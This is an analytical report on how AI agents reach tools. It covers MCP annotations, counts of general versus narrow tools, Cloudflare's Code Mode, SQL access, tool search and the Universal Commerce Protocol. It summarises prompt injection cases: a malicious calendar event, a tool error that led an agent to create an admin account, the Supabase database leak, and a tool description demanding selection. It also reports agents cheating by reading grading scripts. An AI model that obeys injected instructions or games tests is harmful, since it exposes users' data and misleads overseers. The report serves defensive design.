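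Many developers leave the hints out. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had none. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers, which users reach over the internet instead of installing. They found at least one hint on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the collection and put all four hints on every tool. Without that publisher, the figure was 53%. They noted that a client has to learn, tool by tool, anything the hints can't express.

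Even accurate hints would not cover the danger of combining tools. The maintainers described a prompt injection attack in which an agent read instructions from a malicious calendar event and could carry them out with a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The calendar lookup was narrow, and the risk came from having the code-running tool in the same session.

Developers have proposed further hints, including some for private data and untrusted content. The Model Context Protocol group reviewing them has not yet decided between a few well-defined hints and a richer vocabulary. For now, safety depends mostly on safeguards outside the protocol. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and the maintainers advise developers to use sandboxes or network controls where they need a guarantee.

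### Counting 177,436 tools

MCP servers publish their tools in a common form, so researchers can count the tools developers offer to agents. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, did this for November 2024 to February 2026.

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a mark of interest from another user. Adding servers from Smithery, a separate registry, and from two popular lists brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers without stars, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to exclude projects that were not working servers or did not clearly describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Stein took the tool descriptions from the projects' documentation and did not run the servers, so the study counted the tools developers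 said they offered.

The same model then labelled each server by the environment it let an agent access. A server for one company's interface, an internal database or a preset service counted as narrow-purpose. A server for controlling a browser, a whole computer or any file on it counted as general-purpose. Each tool received the same label as its server.

Stein estimated use by matching the servers to monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. The matching succeeded for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, about a fifth of the servers and a quarter of the tools.

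| Measure | General-purpose share |
|---|---|
| Downloads at the start, November 2024 | 41% |
| Downloads at the end, February 2026 | 50% |
| Published servers, throughout | about 21% |
| Downloads over the whole period | 45.4% |
| Published tools over the whole period | 14.3% |

Developers kept publishing narrow and general servers in roughly the same proportion, while users downloaded more of the general ones. Most of the growth came from tools for controlling browsers and computers. About 94% of general-purpose downloads were servers that let an agent change something, not just read it.

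Downloads of narrow servers still grew. Monthly downloads of all servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so narrow servers alone had far more downloads at the end of that period than all servers combined had at the start.

### What the rise in downloads shows

Download counts measure installations, and an agent may call an installed server a thousand times or never. Stein warned that the figures may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. Download counts also leave out remote servers, which need no download. In Afsar's registry counts, servers available only remotely grew from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total in 39 days. Many of these probably belong to companies offering access to their own services, so download counts may understate the use of narrow tools.

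Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. The 13 most popular on npm accounted for 79.3% of server downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI for 42.9%. A change in the popularity of one or two servers, or a wrong label on one of them, could therefore explain much of a nine-point rise.

The labels are also coarse. Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser, counts as general-purpose. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists 21 tools for it, including `browser_run_code` but also `browser_close`. Conversely, a server that accepted any SQL for an internal database would probably count as narrow, because Stein's label concerns the environment and not the message. The server's query tool would still be an escape hatch by the schema test. The instructions to the model also included an example in which a server with almost no documentation counted as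 general-purpose.

Six human experts each labelled 100 servers, and the model's 72% agreement with them is weaker than it sounds. Someone who called every server narrow would have agreed with the model about 79% of the time, because it labelled only about 21% of all servers general-purpose. Stein also reported a kappa of 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are therefore somewhat informative, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

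Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that narrow tools failed. Software and IT servers made up 90% of downloads, and programmers have always needed browsers and command lines. If more of them began using agents to test websites, the general-purpose share would rise without anyone giving up a narrow tool. Agents may also work more efficiently with general tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that agents with a command shell needed fewer calls and less text than agents with only specific tools, and that a similar share of their calls succeeded. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether a suitable narrow tool was available each time an agent used a general one, and download counts don't include that information.

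The trend is also hard to project. Stein's fitted curve levels off at a general-purpose share of 55%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 100%.

### Calls instead of downloads

Later studies have counted actual calls, although none repeats Stein's measurement over time. The largest, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected almost two million tool calls from programmers who had agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. In data up to September 2026, about 46% of the calls were shell commands and 1.4% were to tools from MCP servers that users had installed.

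Most of these agents thus had a general tool built in and rarely needed MCP to get one. Stein's figures therefore miss a lot of general-purpose tool use by programmers, which biases them in the opposite direction from the undercount of remote servers. The programmers were early adopters working on public projects, so the percentages may not hold for other programmers, let alone for office work.

*APEX-Harm* (2026) covers office work, but it reports 180 test runs in which an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.8 was under attack. The agent had separate MCP servers for files, spreadsheets, documents, email and running code. Code execution accounted for 87.6% of 8,700 calls, and the spreadsheet server for 3%. The agent often wrote Python to search files and inspect spreadsheets, although it had dedicated servers for both. This is closer to evidence that general tools displace narrow ones, but it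 comes from one model under attack, and the dedicated tools may not have been able to do everything the Python code did.

Installing a server also does not mean that an agent will use it. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same six-step task with either GitHub's MCP server or a command line, and found that the agents frequently ignored the interface they were assigned.

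Another count of published tools is broadly consistent with Stein's finding that most have a specific purpose. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 44.4% of tools operate a particular platform, 14.8% access the web and 5% run terminal commands. These categories don't match Stein's exactly, since a web access tool might fetch any page or only one company's. The study also found sensitive abilities in many types of server, which is another problem with giving each server a single label.

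### When a tool's name says little

Stein considered general tools harder to govern than narrow ones. They also make oversight by tool name less effective. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users permit or block narrow tools by name, but asks them to review riskier general actions such as fetching data from websites. As agents rely more on general tools, users have to review more calls one by one, which Stein expected to become arduous.

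Regulators face a similar problem. Stein's project, which included work with the Bank of England, counted servers that could make payments. Their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, an early sign that agents were starting to handle money. But an agent can also pay by logging in to a bank's website through a browser tool, and a count of payment tools would miss that payment. Stein concluded that if the shift continued, keeping track of tools would reveal less and less about what agents do in each industry.

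A recent change to MCP makes tool names easier to use for oversight. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes, clients that call a server over HTTP must repeat the tool's name in a header outside the message body. A gateway between the client and server can then route or limit calls without reading the body. If a shop's gateway allows an agent 20 refunds an hour, each capped at 100 dollars, the shop can lose at most 2,000 dollars an hour through refunds. A limit of 20 shell commands an hour sets no comparable maximum, because a single command can start a program that does thousands of things.

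Stein suggested making permission depend on the context of each call, and requiring a person to authenticate large transfers and other consequential actions. Overseers can also read each call's arguments. Baumann and colleagues had the text of the shell commands, so they could separate version-control commands (10.5% of all calls) from those that used the network (1.6%). Reading the arguments works less well when a command starts a Python script, because the log shows that Python ran, but a reviewer has to find and read the script to learn what it did.

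## Large APIs and databases: one code or query tool in place of many operations

MCP lets each server define its own tools, so a company with a large service can offer either one narrow tool for each operation or a few general tools that accept code or queries. The general tools give a language model less text to process, because it has to process the description of every tool it might use.

### What tool descriptions cost

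A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Tool descriptions share this space, called the context window, with the user's request and the results of earlier calls. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an agent connected to five common services, including GitHub and Slack. The descriptions of their 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything.

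The agent also sends the descriptions again with every request, because a model retains nothing between requests, as Alier Forment and colleagues point out. Over twenty exchanges, the descriptions of those 58 tools would total 1.1 million tokens. Vendors discount repeated text, so the cost grows more slowly than the token count. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, give list prices for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that charge a tenth as much for repeated input. But the repeated descriptions still take up just as much space in the context window.

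Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has an extreme version of this problem. Customers' programs control its products through an API, a set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and this one has more than 2,500 operations. Cloudflare compares three ways of offering them to agents:

| Approach | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
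| One tool per operation, full descriptions | 2,594 | about 1,170,000 | about 450 |
| One tool per operation, required parameters only | 2,594 | about 244,000 | about 94 |
| Code Mode | 2 | about 1,000 | less than 1 |

The full descriptions would not fit in most models' context windows. The shortened ones would fit in some, but would take up much of the space and hide every optional setting from the agent. Code Mode uses 1,000 tokens however many operations Cloudflare adds.

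Controllers, banks and website operators often turned to an escape hatch because the standard list lacked something they needed. Cloudflare's list is complete but too long. A committee that fills every gap in a standard with another narrow action could therefore give agents a new reason to use a general one.

### How two tools reach 2,500 operations

Code Mode's two tools are search() and execute(), and each takes one parameter, a string of JavaScript code. (Cloudflare has since added a third tool for searching its documentation.) Carey, in *Code Mode*, works through a request to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic:

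1. The agent reads Cloudflare's documentation and learns that it needs firewall and attack-protection rules.
2. It writes a short program that goes through the machine-readable description of the API and picks out operations whose paths mention firewalls or rule sets. It sends this program to search().
3. Cloudflare's server runs the program and returns ten operations, each with a brief summary. The rest of the API description never reaches the model.
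4. With a second search, the agent looks up the permitted values of one field and finds the code for the protection it wants, ddos_l7.
5. The agent sends execute() a program that requests the site's existing rule sets, and learns that suitable ones are already there.
6. It uses execute() again to fetch the settings of both rule sets at once.

The program in the fifth step looks roughly like this:

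```js
async () => {
  const reply = await cloudflare.request({
    method: "GET", path: `/zones/${zoneId}/rulesets`
  });
  return reply.result.map(set => set.name);
}
```

Code can also keep large results out of the model's context window. Anthropic describes an agent that must find which of 20 colleagues overspent their travel budgets. If it calls a tool for each person, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context window. A script can add them up outside it and return only the names of the two or three people who overspent.

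### What limits the code

The execute() tool fails the schema test because its schema specifies only a string. If the program above used DELETE instead of GET and added a rule set's identifier to the path, it would remove that rule set, and the schema would still accept it. The system that runs the code therefore has to limit what execute() can do.

Cloudflare runs each program in an isolate, a lightweight sandbox with no file system and no stored settings from which the program could leak secrets. The program can't open its own network connections unless the operator allows it. It reaches the API by calling a function the server supplies, which attaches the credential, so the program can use the credential but can't read it. When users connect an agent, they choose its permissions, and Cloudflare restricts the agent's access token (a digital pass) to those permissions.

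These barriers block different actions. Suppose an access token lets an agent read every setting but edit only DNS records, which direct visitors from a site's name to its server. If the agent were manipulated, the sandbox would stop it from copying files from Cloudflare's server, and the token would stop it from switching off the firewall. The agent could still send every visitor to the wrong place, because the token permits it to edit DNS records and the sandbox would not block those edits.

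The API also controls Workers, a product that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. An agent with permission to deploy those programs could publish one with the network access that its sandboxed code lacks.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can do harm from inside a sandbox. A malicious tool returned an error message containing instructions. When the agent rewrote its program to handle the error, it followed the instructions and created an unauthorised administrator account, using only tools it was allowed to call. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Current models may be harder to fool, but a sandbox would not prevent the harm if one of them made the same mistake.

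### When a general tool stays narrow

A defender of Code Mode could argue that execute() is narrow because it is just a convenient way to make many narrow calls. This holds if the sandbox blocks every other effect and the server checks each call against the agent's permissions before carrying it out. Suppose an online shop lets an agent submit scripts that can only call refund(order_id, amount) and cancel_order(order_id), and it limits refunds to 100 dollars. Under those conditions, a script can only produce a sequence of effects that the agent's permissions already allow. If the tool's definition names the two operations and their limits, a reader can list the allowed effects without reading the script.

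The server needs to check each call that a script makes. If it checks only whether the agent may run a script, the script can do whatever the credential allows. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers that running code does not replace authorisation, and tells them to enforce permissions and any required approvals inside each tool, or in the function that sends requests, before anything changes.

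Controls that count or display outer calls also have to move to the operations inside those calls. A gateway's hourly limit would count a script that made 500 refunds as one call, so the shop has to count refunds where it issues them. Human approval also becomes harder, because the reviewer must work out what a script's loops will do with data the script has not yet fetched.

Anthropic's version, programmatic tool calling, keeps the calls inside a script visible to the developer. When a script calls one of the developer's tools, the script pauses and the developer's application receives an ordinary request with the tool's name and arguments, marked as coming from a script. Developers also choose which tools scripts may call. A shop could let scripts look up orders but require the agent to request each refund separately.

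Cloudflare's search-and-execute design is harder to check this way, because its request function accepts any method and path. The server can inspect both, but someone must decide which of the 2,594 operations to allow. Many operators will probably rely on the permissions of the access token instead. execute() is fairly narrow with a token that can only read one product's settings, but an administrator's token makes it an escape hatch for the whole account.

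### Why "read only" does not keep data private

A database tool that accepts raw SQL also takes a string and runs it, but it usually has no list of narrow operations underneath. The database checks permission to use tables, and sometimes individual rows or columns, but it does not check what a query is for. Counting the customers in Leeds and copying every customer's address may require the same permission to read the customer table.

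A read-only tool like Google Cloud's prevents changes, but it still returns rows to the agent, which can put them in a reply, an email or a web request outside the database's control.

In 2025, a team at General Analysis showed how this can go wrong with the MCP server of Supabase, whose databases many app developers use. The team placed instructions in messages of the kind that an app's users can submit. When a developer asked a coding agent to read those messages, the agent could follow the instructions, fetch private data and write it into a field that the attacker could see. The agent could do this because its database account already had access to the data.

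Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, noted that the account used a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can see. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass these rules, but acknowledged that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true because the rules still applied to everyone except the privileged role. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the flaw had been demonstrated but was not known to have caused a breach.

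Read-only mode would have prevented the agent from writing the data back into the database. But Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in that mode, and an agent that can send email has another way to get the data out. The company had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model to ignore embedded commands, and experimented with models that look for dangerous content. It found these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

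Supabase's main advice is to keep agents away from production data and give them development databases or anonymised copies. It also acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their production database, often alone and without a security team. These developers may therefore be the least likely to follow the advice, even though they need it most.

### Named queries

Developers can instead offer prewritten queries with parameters, as Google's database toolkit recommends. For the travel-budget question, Anthropic uses three tools: get_team_members(department), get_expenses(user_id, quarter) and get_budget_by_level(level). If each of them runs a fixed query on a company database, they compare with raw SQL as follows:

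| Interface | What a manipulated agent can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw SQL | everything its account can read | everything its account can change |
| Read-only SQL | everything its account can read | nothing |
| Named queries | team lists, budget limits and one person's expenses per call | nothing |
| Scripts that call named queries | the same kinds of data, for as many people as the script requests | nothing |

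Scripts that call named queries offer much of the convenience of SQL. The agent can answer the budget question with a single script, and the script can't read the payroll table because no query exposes it. This approach is somewhat less efficient and flexible than SQL. With SQL, the database could add up the expenses itself, whereas the script has to fetch every item first. If the agent needs to find out which airline the team uses most, and the expense records don't include airlines, a developer has to write another query.

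A named query still needs a check on who is calling it. Without one, a script could call get_expenses(user_id, quarter) for every employee in the company. The server can prevent this by returning expenses only for people the caller manages.

### Finding tools on demand

Saving tokens does not require a general tool, because an agent can start with a tool for searching the catalogue and load only the descriptions it needs. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting load from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests, it also raised accuracy in choosing tools from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% with Opus 4.5.

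Both approaches are in use. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found on-demand loading in Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. OpenCode had an experimental mode that replaced all its MCP tools with one execute tool.

Arcade.dev, where Partee and colleagues work, offers the best comparison with Cloudflare. Its public catalogue contains 8,252 tools, whose descriptions total about 1.76 million tokens, and agents reach them through an interface of 993 tokens. Arcade thus matches Code Mode's fixed token use while covering three times as many operations. An agent describes a task, receives the five tools that match best, and runs one by name. For every call, Arcade checks that the user has consented to the service and that the organisation permits the tool.

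Each action therefore keeps its own name and parameters, so an operator can still block a single tool or cap a single amount. This control is a considerable advantage over sending a string of code, and it weakens the argument that large APIs need an escape hatch.

Search saves less when an organisation has already shortened its tool list. In tests by Partee and colleagues, search used 17% fewer input tokens than a fixed list of 100 tools with Codex and 40% fewer with Claude Code, and agents completed about as many tasks. Search cut the bill by 22% with Claude Code but only 5.5% with Codex, and the Codex saving could be chance. Each search takes an extra turn, and the company estimates that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools.

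Search can also miss tools that an agent needs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), where agents searched a registry of 511 tools, the strongest models found about 87% to 88% of the tools they needed. Arcade's first search found every required tool in 304 of 327 Codex sessions. When a search fails, an agent with a shell may well use the shell instead.

Finding a tool through search also shouldn't count as permission to use it. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) added a malicious tool with an instruction in its description to always select it. A language model that chose tools for the agent included it in all 39 tasks. Rai advises against treating such a choice as authorisation, and Arcade's separate check on each call follows that principle.

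### How well agents work with each kind of tool

An early comparison favoured specific tools. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, extended TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do office and programming work. They added Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and offered the firm's services as 18,505 tools, nearly 17,000 of them for Azure. Agents attempted 175 of the original firm's tasks with a text-based web browser, with a search tool that found specific tools, or with a few tools that the researchers had picked for each task. The table shows four of the six models, with scores out of 100 that include partial credit:

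| Model | Browser | Tool search | Hand-picked tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 |

Across all six models, tool search beat the browser by 5.4 points on average, and hand-picked tools beat it by 13.8. Specific tools were also cheaper. GPT-5 cost $2.20 per task with the browser and $0.85 with tool search. The three best models completed nine of the ten simple Azure tasks, such as tagging a resource, but no model solved more than one of the seven complex ones. During the Azure tests, GPT-5 also permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake.

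*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit from adding 158 specific tools to agents that otherwise worked by clicking and typing on a screen. o3's success rate rose from 8.3% to 20.4%.

These results show that specific tools worked better than web pages and screens, which are only one kind of general tool. *TheMCPCompany* did not test specific tools against code, because its tool-search agents also had a shell and could run Python.

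*Is Bash All You Need?* did, using 174 tasks from the same simulated firm. Its researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, built 60 specific tools and compared several ways of working:

| Interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific tools, called one at a time | 44.9 | 45.3 |
| Scripts that can call only those tools | 52.9 | 45.1 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 |

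The shell's lead was smaller on a second set of tasks, from banking, consulting and law, where Opus 4.8 scored 48.5 with the shell and 41.1 with specific tools. Some of the lead may come from operations that the shell could reach but the 60 tools did not cover.

The shell also let agents cheat. During development, some found answers in the test's public grading scripts or read the simulated colleagues' files instead of contacting them. The researchers closed these routes before the final runs, but a company using agents may not know which routes to close. The researchers recommend the shell where a company can isolate it, and scripts over a fixed catalogue where security rules require such a catalogue.

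Those scripts gave up much of the shell's advantage, but they roughly matched or beat separate calls on the simulated firm's tasks. Other tests suggest that agents can write scripts without losing accuracy. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 14 models were at least as accurate when they called tools through code. The other three were older GPT models that often wrote faulty line breaks.

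Rai tested three small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Having the model write scripts used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than loading every tool description and calling tools one at a time. With scripts, the success rate rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, with no clear change for the third. In a small trial with 2,000 tools, loading every description overflowed the context window, while the agent that wrote scripts completed nine of ten tasks. A company can therefore get most of Code Mode's token savings and still limit scripts to a list of narrow actions.

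It is less certain how much performance an operator loses by withholding a shell. *SlackBench* (2026), a November test of agents on collaborative software projects, compared command-line tools with MCP tools. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 73.7 with the command line and 72.7 with MCP, while GPT-5.5 averaged 59.9 and 45.5. The gap was also small for the older Opus 4.7 and large for GPT-5.4-Mini, so it may depend more on the model family, or on the software that runs the agent, than on the model's age. Opus 4.8 scored 24 points lower with the 60 specific tools, which suggests that the tasks and the catalogue matter too. An operator should therefore try a better catalogue before concluding that its agents need a shell.

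## Universal Commerce Protocol: a new list of shopping actions for AI agents

A company that wants its agents to use narrow actions usually has to write the list of actions itself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an attempt to write one that every shop and shopping agent can share. Google and Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, published it in January 2026 with Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. It is less than a year old, so it offers little evidence of how a shared list changes over time. But its designers had to decide at the start how to handle needs the list doesn't cover, and they allowed both private extensions and a handoff to the human buyer.

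### Buying a suitcase

A capability in UCP is a named piece of functionality, such as checkout or order, that an agent can discover and call. Each shop lists the capabilities it supports in a profile, a file at a fixed address on its website. The agent sends the address of its own profile with every request. Agents can make these calls over several transports, including MCP.

Suppose Elisa asks an agent to buy her a carry-on suitcase for $265.50, the item in UCP's sample checkout:

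1. The agent calls `create_checkout` with the suitcase's item number. The shop opens a checkout and marks it `incomplete`, because it has no delivery address.
2. The agent calls `update_checkout` with Elisa's name, email and address, and selects free shipping. The shop now has everything it needs and changes the state to `ready_for_complete`.
3. The agent gets a payment token from a provider such as Google Pay. The token stands in for Elisa's card, so the agent doesn't need to handle the card number.
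4. The agent calls `complete_checkout` with the token. Elisa's bank wants to confirm her identity, so the shop changes the state to `requires_escalation` and returns a web address in a field called `continue_url`.
5. The agent opens that page for Elisa, who passes the bank's check. The agent calls `complete_checkout` again, and the shop takes the payment.

Many purchases skip the escalation. Afterwards, the shop can use the order capability to report shipping, delivery and refunds.

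These operations pass the schema test. A shop that follows the standard can respond to `complete_checkout` only by selling the listed items at the stated total, refusing, or asking for something more. A checker that saves the shop's last reply can read the total from it and stop the agent from spending more than Elisa allowed.

### Names that show who defined an extension

An extension adds fields to a capability. In the suitcase purchase, the address and shipping options come from an official extension called fulfillment. A shop that sells only downloads can leave it out.

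UCP reserves names that begin with `dev.ucp` for official entries. Anyone else can publish an extension whose name begins with a domain they own, written in reverse. In Shopify's example, a loyalty company that owns loyaltyprovider.com defines `com.loyaltyprovider.points` without asking permission. Every extension must have a schema, which the agent's software merges with the schema of the capability it extends. The software can then check each message against the combined schema.

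Before downloading a schema that a shop has declared, the agent must check where it comes from. It takes the host in the schema's web address, reverses the parts, and compares the result with the extension's name. The two must match exactly, or the name must continue after the reversed host with a dot. UCP's August specification gives these examples, among others:

| Name | Host of the schema | Host reversed | Result |
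|---|---|---|---|
| `com.example.pay` | example.com | `com.example` | accept |
| `com.example.pay` | pay.example.com | `com.example.pay` | accept |
| `com.example.pay` | evil.example | `example.evil` | reject |
| `com.examplecorp.pay` | example.com | `com.example` | reject |

The last name begins with the right letters but has no dot after them, so the owner of example.com can't publish under a name that belongs to another domain. The January and April specifications required agents to make a similar check but only recommended rejecting an entry that failed. The August version requires agents to reject the entry and forbids them from downloading the schema.

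The check proves who published an extension, but not that the extension is safe. UCP describes it as establishing "provenance, not trust". A fraudster who registers a domain can publish an extension under it and pass the check. The check can also fail to distinguish between customers of a hosting service who share a domain, so UCP tells publishers to use a domain that they alone control. Because agents check the domain when they negotiate, someone who buys a lapsed domain can take over the names under it.

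UCP requires extensions to have schemas but does not require those schemas to be narrow, so even an honest publisher can define a dangerous extension. Suppose the owner of example.com publishes `com.example.shopping.command`, whose schema adds one text field called `instruction`. This extension satisfies the naming rules but is an obvious escape hatch. The maker of an agent therefore has to read an extension before deciding to support it.

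### When the shop has loyalty points and the agent doesn't

For each session, the shop works out which capabilities and extensions are active. It keeps the names that appear in both profiles and picks the latest version of each that both sides support. It then removes any extension that has lost every capability it extends, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove.

Here is how that might work for Elisa's suitcase, with an invented gift-wrapping extension to show the last step:

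| Entry | Extends | Shop lists it | Agent lists it | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checkout | | yes | yes | yes |
| cart | | yes | no | no |
| fulfillment | checkout | yes | yes | yes |
| `com.loyaltyprovider.points` | checkout | yes | no | no |
| `com.example.gift_wrap` | cart | yes | yes | no |

Both sides support gift wrapping, but it extends the cart, which the agent lacks, so the shop drops it.

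Now suppose Elisa has points worth $10. The agent doesn't list the loyalty extension, so the shop leaves the loyalty fields out of its replies. The purchase goes through at $265.50, and Elisa may never learn that she could have paid $255.50. No message reports an error, because the exchange followed the protocol. A careful agent could read the shop's public profile, notice the loyalty extension it can't use, and tell her.

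This silence is the downside of a useful safety property. A shop can't activate an extension that the agent hasn't declared, so an agent's maker can limit what the agent handles by keeping its profile short. In plain MCP, by contrast, a server can change its list of tools on its own.

### What the official list gained in 2026

The table counts official entries in the three main versions and a later draft. It draws on UCP's January specification, its list for April, and its *Core Concepts*, which shows the draft.

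| Version | Capabilities | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3: checkout, order, identity linking | at least 3: fulfillment, discounts, AP2 mandates |
| April | 6: the above, plus cart, catalogue search and catalogue lookup | 4: the above, plus buyer consent |
| August | about 10: the above, plus location search, location lookup, permalinks and Ask | about 8: the above, plus loyalty, payment authentication, split payments and payment terms |
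| Later draft | 12: the above, plus hotel booking and food ordering | 10: the above, plus food delivery and tips |

Identity linking lets an agent act through the buyer's account at a shop, and an AP2 mandate is signed proof that the buyer authorised a purchase. The August figures are the draft's totals minus food and lodging. They are approximate because UCP presents its lists as examples and can add compatible items to a version after publishing it. The stored list for April also includes payment authentication, but Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* places that feature in the August release.

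Most of the additions are narrow. Location search finds shops, and split payments divide one total among several payment methods. Catalogue search accepts free text, but its definition limits it to products.

Ask comes closest to being general-purpose. UCP's *Schema Reference* defines it as a free-form question that the shop answers in text, for matters that no other capability covers. It is read-only, so a question can't change an order, but the information it might disclose depends on what the shop has connected to it. Answers drawn from a page about returns are harmless, but if a language model with access to customer records writes them, a cleverly worded question might extract somebody else's address. Ask therefore passes the schema test for changes but fails it for disclosures, much as a read-only SQL tool does. UCP limits Ask's role by directing questions to a dedicated operation where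 one exists, but software can't easily enforce a rule that depends on what a question means.

The August version also has Actions, which are pieces of work that a shop hands to the agent, such as getting a student's status verified before a discount becomes final. The standard defines an Action's outer form, and an extension defines its contents. Agents must not treat any field that the extension leaves undefined as an instruction to load content, run code or open a shell. An extension could still define a field as such an instruction, so the protection again depends on which extensions an agent's maker accepts.

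Other changes made the standard narrower. In January, an agent could attach "risk signals" to a purchase to help the shop detect fraud, and the two parties decided privately what these contained. The current version requires each signal's name to show who defined it, and bars agents from presenting the buyer's own claims as signals. The August version also introduced request constraints, which let a shop tighten the rules for the agent's next request. A shop could, for example, accept an order for screws only if the quantity is exactly 100. Constraints can require a field, restrict its value to a fixed list, or combine such conditions, but they cannot express a program or permit anything the schema forbids. Shops can therefore state their own rules without a general-purpose field like the one Ingress NGINX offered.

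The protocol's growth created extra work for developers. Karkusha (2026), in *UCP April 2026*, counted 27 new schemas and five breaking changes in the April release, and the August release broke more. The councils can probably still make breaking changes because the standard is young, but this will be harder once thousands of companies have software that depends on the old forms.

### Who decides what becomes official

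The Tech Council originally governed all the official names. On 24 April 2026 it grew to 16 seats, adding members from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe, according to UCP's *Announcements* (2026). Four days later, Stripe joined Google and Shopify on the Governing Council. Separate technical councils for food, lodging and payments followed between July and September.

A larger council could slow decisions or bring in more companies that want their own features on the list. The specialist councils may offset this, since hotel companies can design a booking action without waiting for retailers to study it. The lodging council formed on 11 August, and the official repository contained a draft of hotel booking by 25 September. If additions continue at that pace, companies will have less reason to rely on private extensions.

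### Handing the purchase to a person

A shop may need to do something that no capability covers, such as checking a buyer's age or showing a preview of an engraving. It can set the checkout to `requires_escalation` and must then supply a `continue_url`. The agent first tries to resolve the problem through the protocol. If it can't, Elisa follows the link and continues where the agent stopped. Some agents can show the shop's checkout page inside their own app, so she doesn't have to leave the conversation. Shops can also return a link when negotiation fails, so a sale is still possible when the shop and the agent have no capabilities in common.

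The website that the link opens can do anything its owner programs it to do, so it is as general as any escape hatch. But a person, rather than the agent, uses it, so the agent gains no new command, and a manipulated agent can do no more than before. Air traffic controllers similarly use the radio when the data link has no suitable message.

The handoff works only if a person is available. An agent that reorders coffee at one in the morning may have to wait for its owner to wake up, and a checkout expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time. The standard also can't guarantee that a person opens the link. An agent with a browser tool could open the page and click through it without a person, which would replace a narrow interface with a very general one. An operator who wants a human to make these decisions has to keep the agent's browser away from checkout pages.

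Shops can also escalate more often than an agent's maker expects. CartAI, which sells checkout software for agents, tested the full process on live Shopify shops and described the results in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*. Its checkouts reached `ready_for_complete`, but when it tried to complete a purchase, it got a reply that the checkout was ineligible and the buyer had to go to the `continue_url`. CartAI compared several shops' profiles and couldn't tell from them which shops would let an agent finish. It asked what controlled the decision but got no answer in the thread.

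This is one developer's account, and CartAI may have lacked a permission the developer didn't know about. Shopify may also have good reasons for caution, such as the risk of fraud. Still, developers who can't predict when a purchase will need a human have more reason to have their agents use a browser instead. A field in the profile showing whether agents may complete purchases would give them less reason to do so.

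### The case for private extensions, and the risk

Shopify argues that retail is too varied for one fixed list. Fulfillment alone includes pickup, split shipments, pre-orders and delivery windows, and the official fulfillment extension is not meant to cover every case. A company with an unusual need can publish its own extension immediately, and the protocol can adopt common patterns later. Handa (2026) made a similar case for Google in *Universal Commerce Protocol*, writing that "one protocol cannot force one workflow."

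UCP's handling of loyalty schemes offers some support for this argument. Its April specification used a company's loyalty scheme as the example of a private extension, and by August there was an official loyalty extension. Companies could therefore use private loyalty extensions while the council worked on a common one.

Shops may come to depend on private versions before a common one exists. If 30 loyalty companies each published an extension, 20 agents would need 600 adapters in total to support them all, compared with 50 for a single official extension, so much of the work saved by a shared standard would return. Agents' makers would probably support only the few largest companies. Shops would then have a reason to choose a loyalty company based on how many agents support it, and the largest companies' private formats could become the de facto standard, as Ingress NGINX's annotations did.

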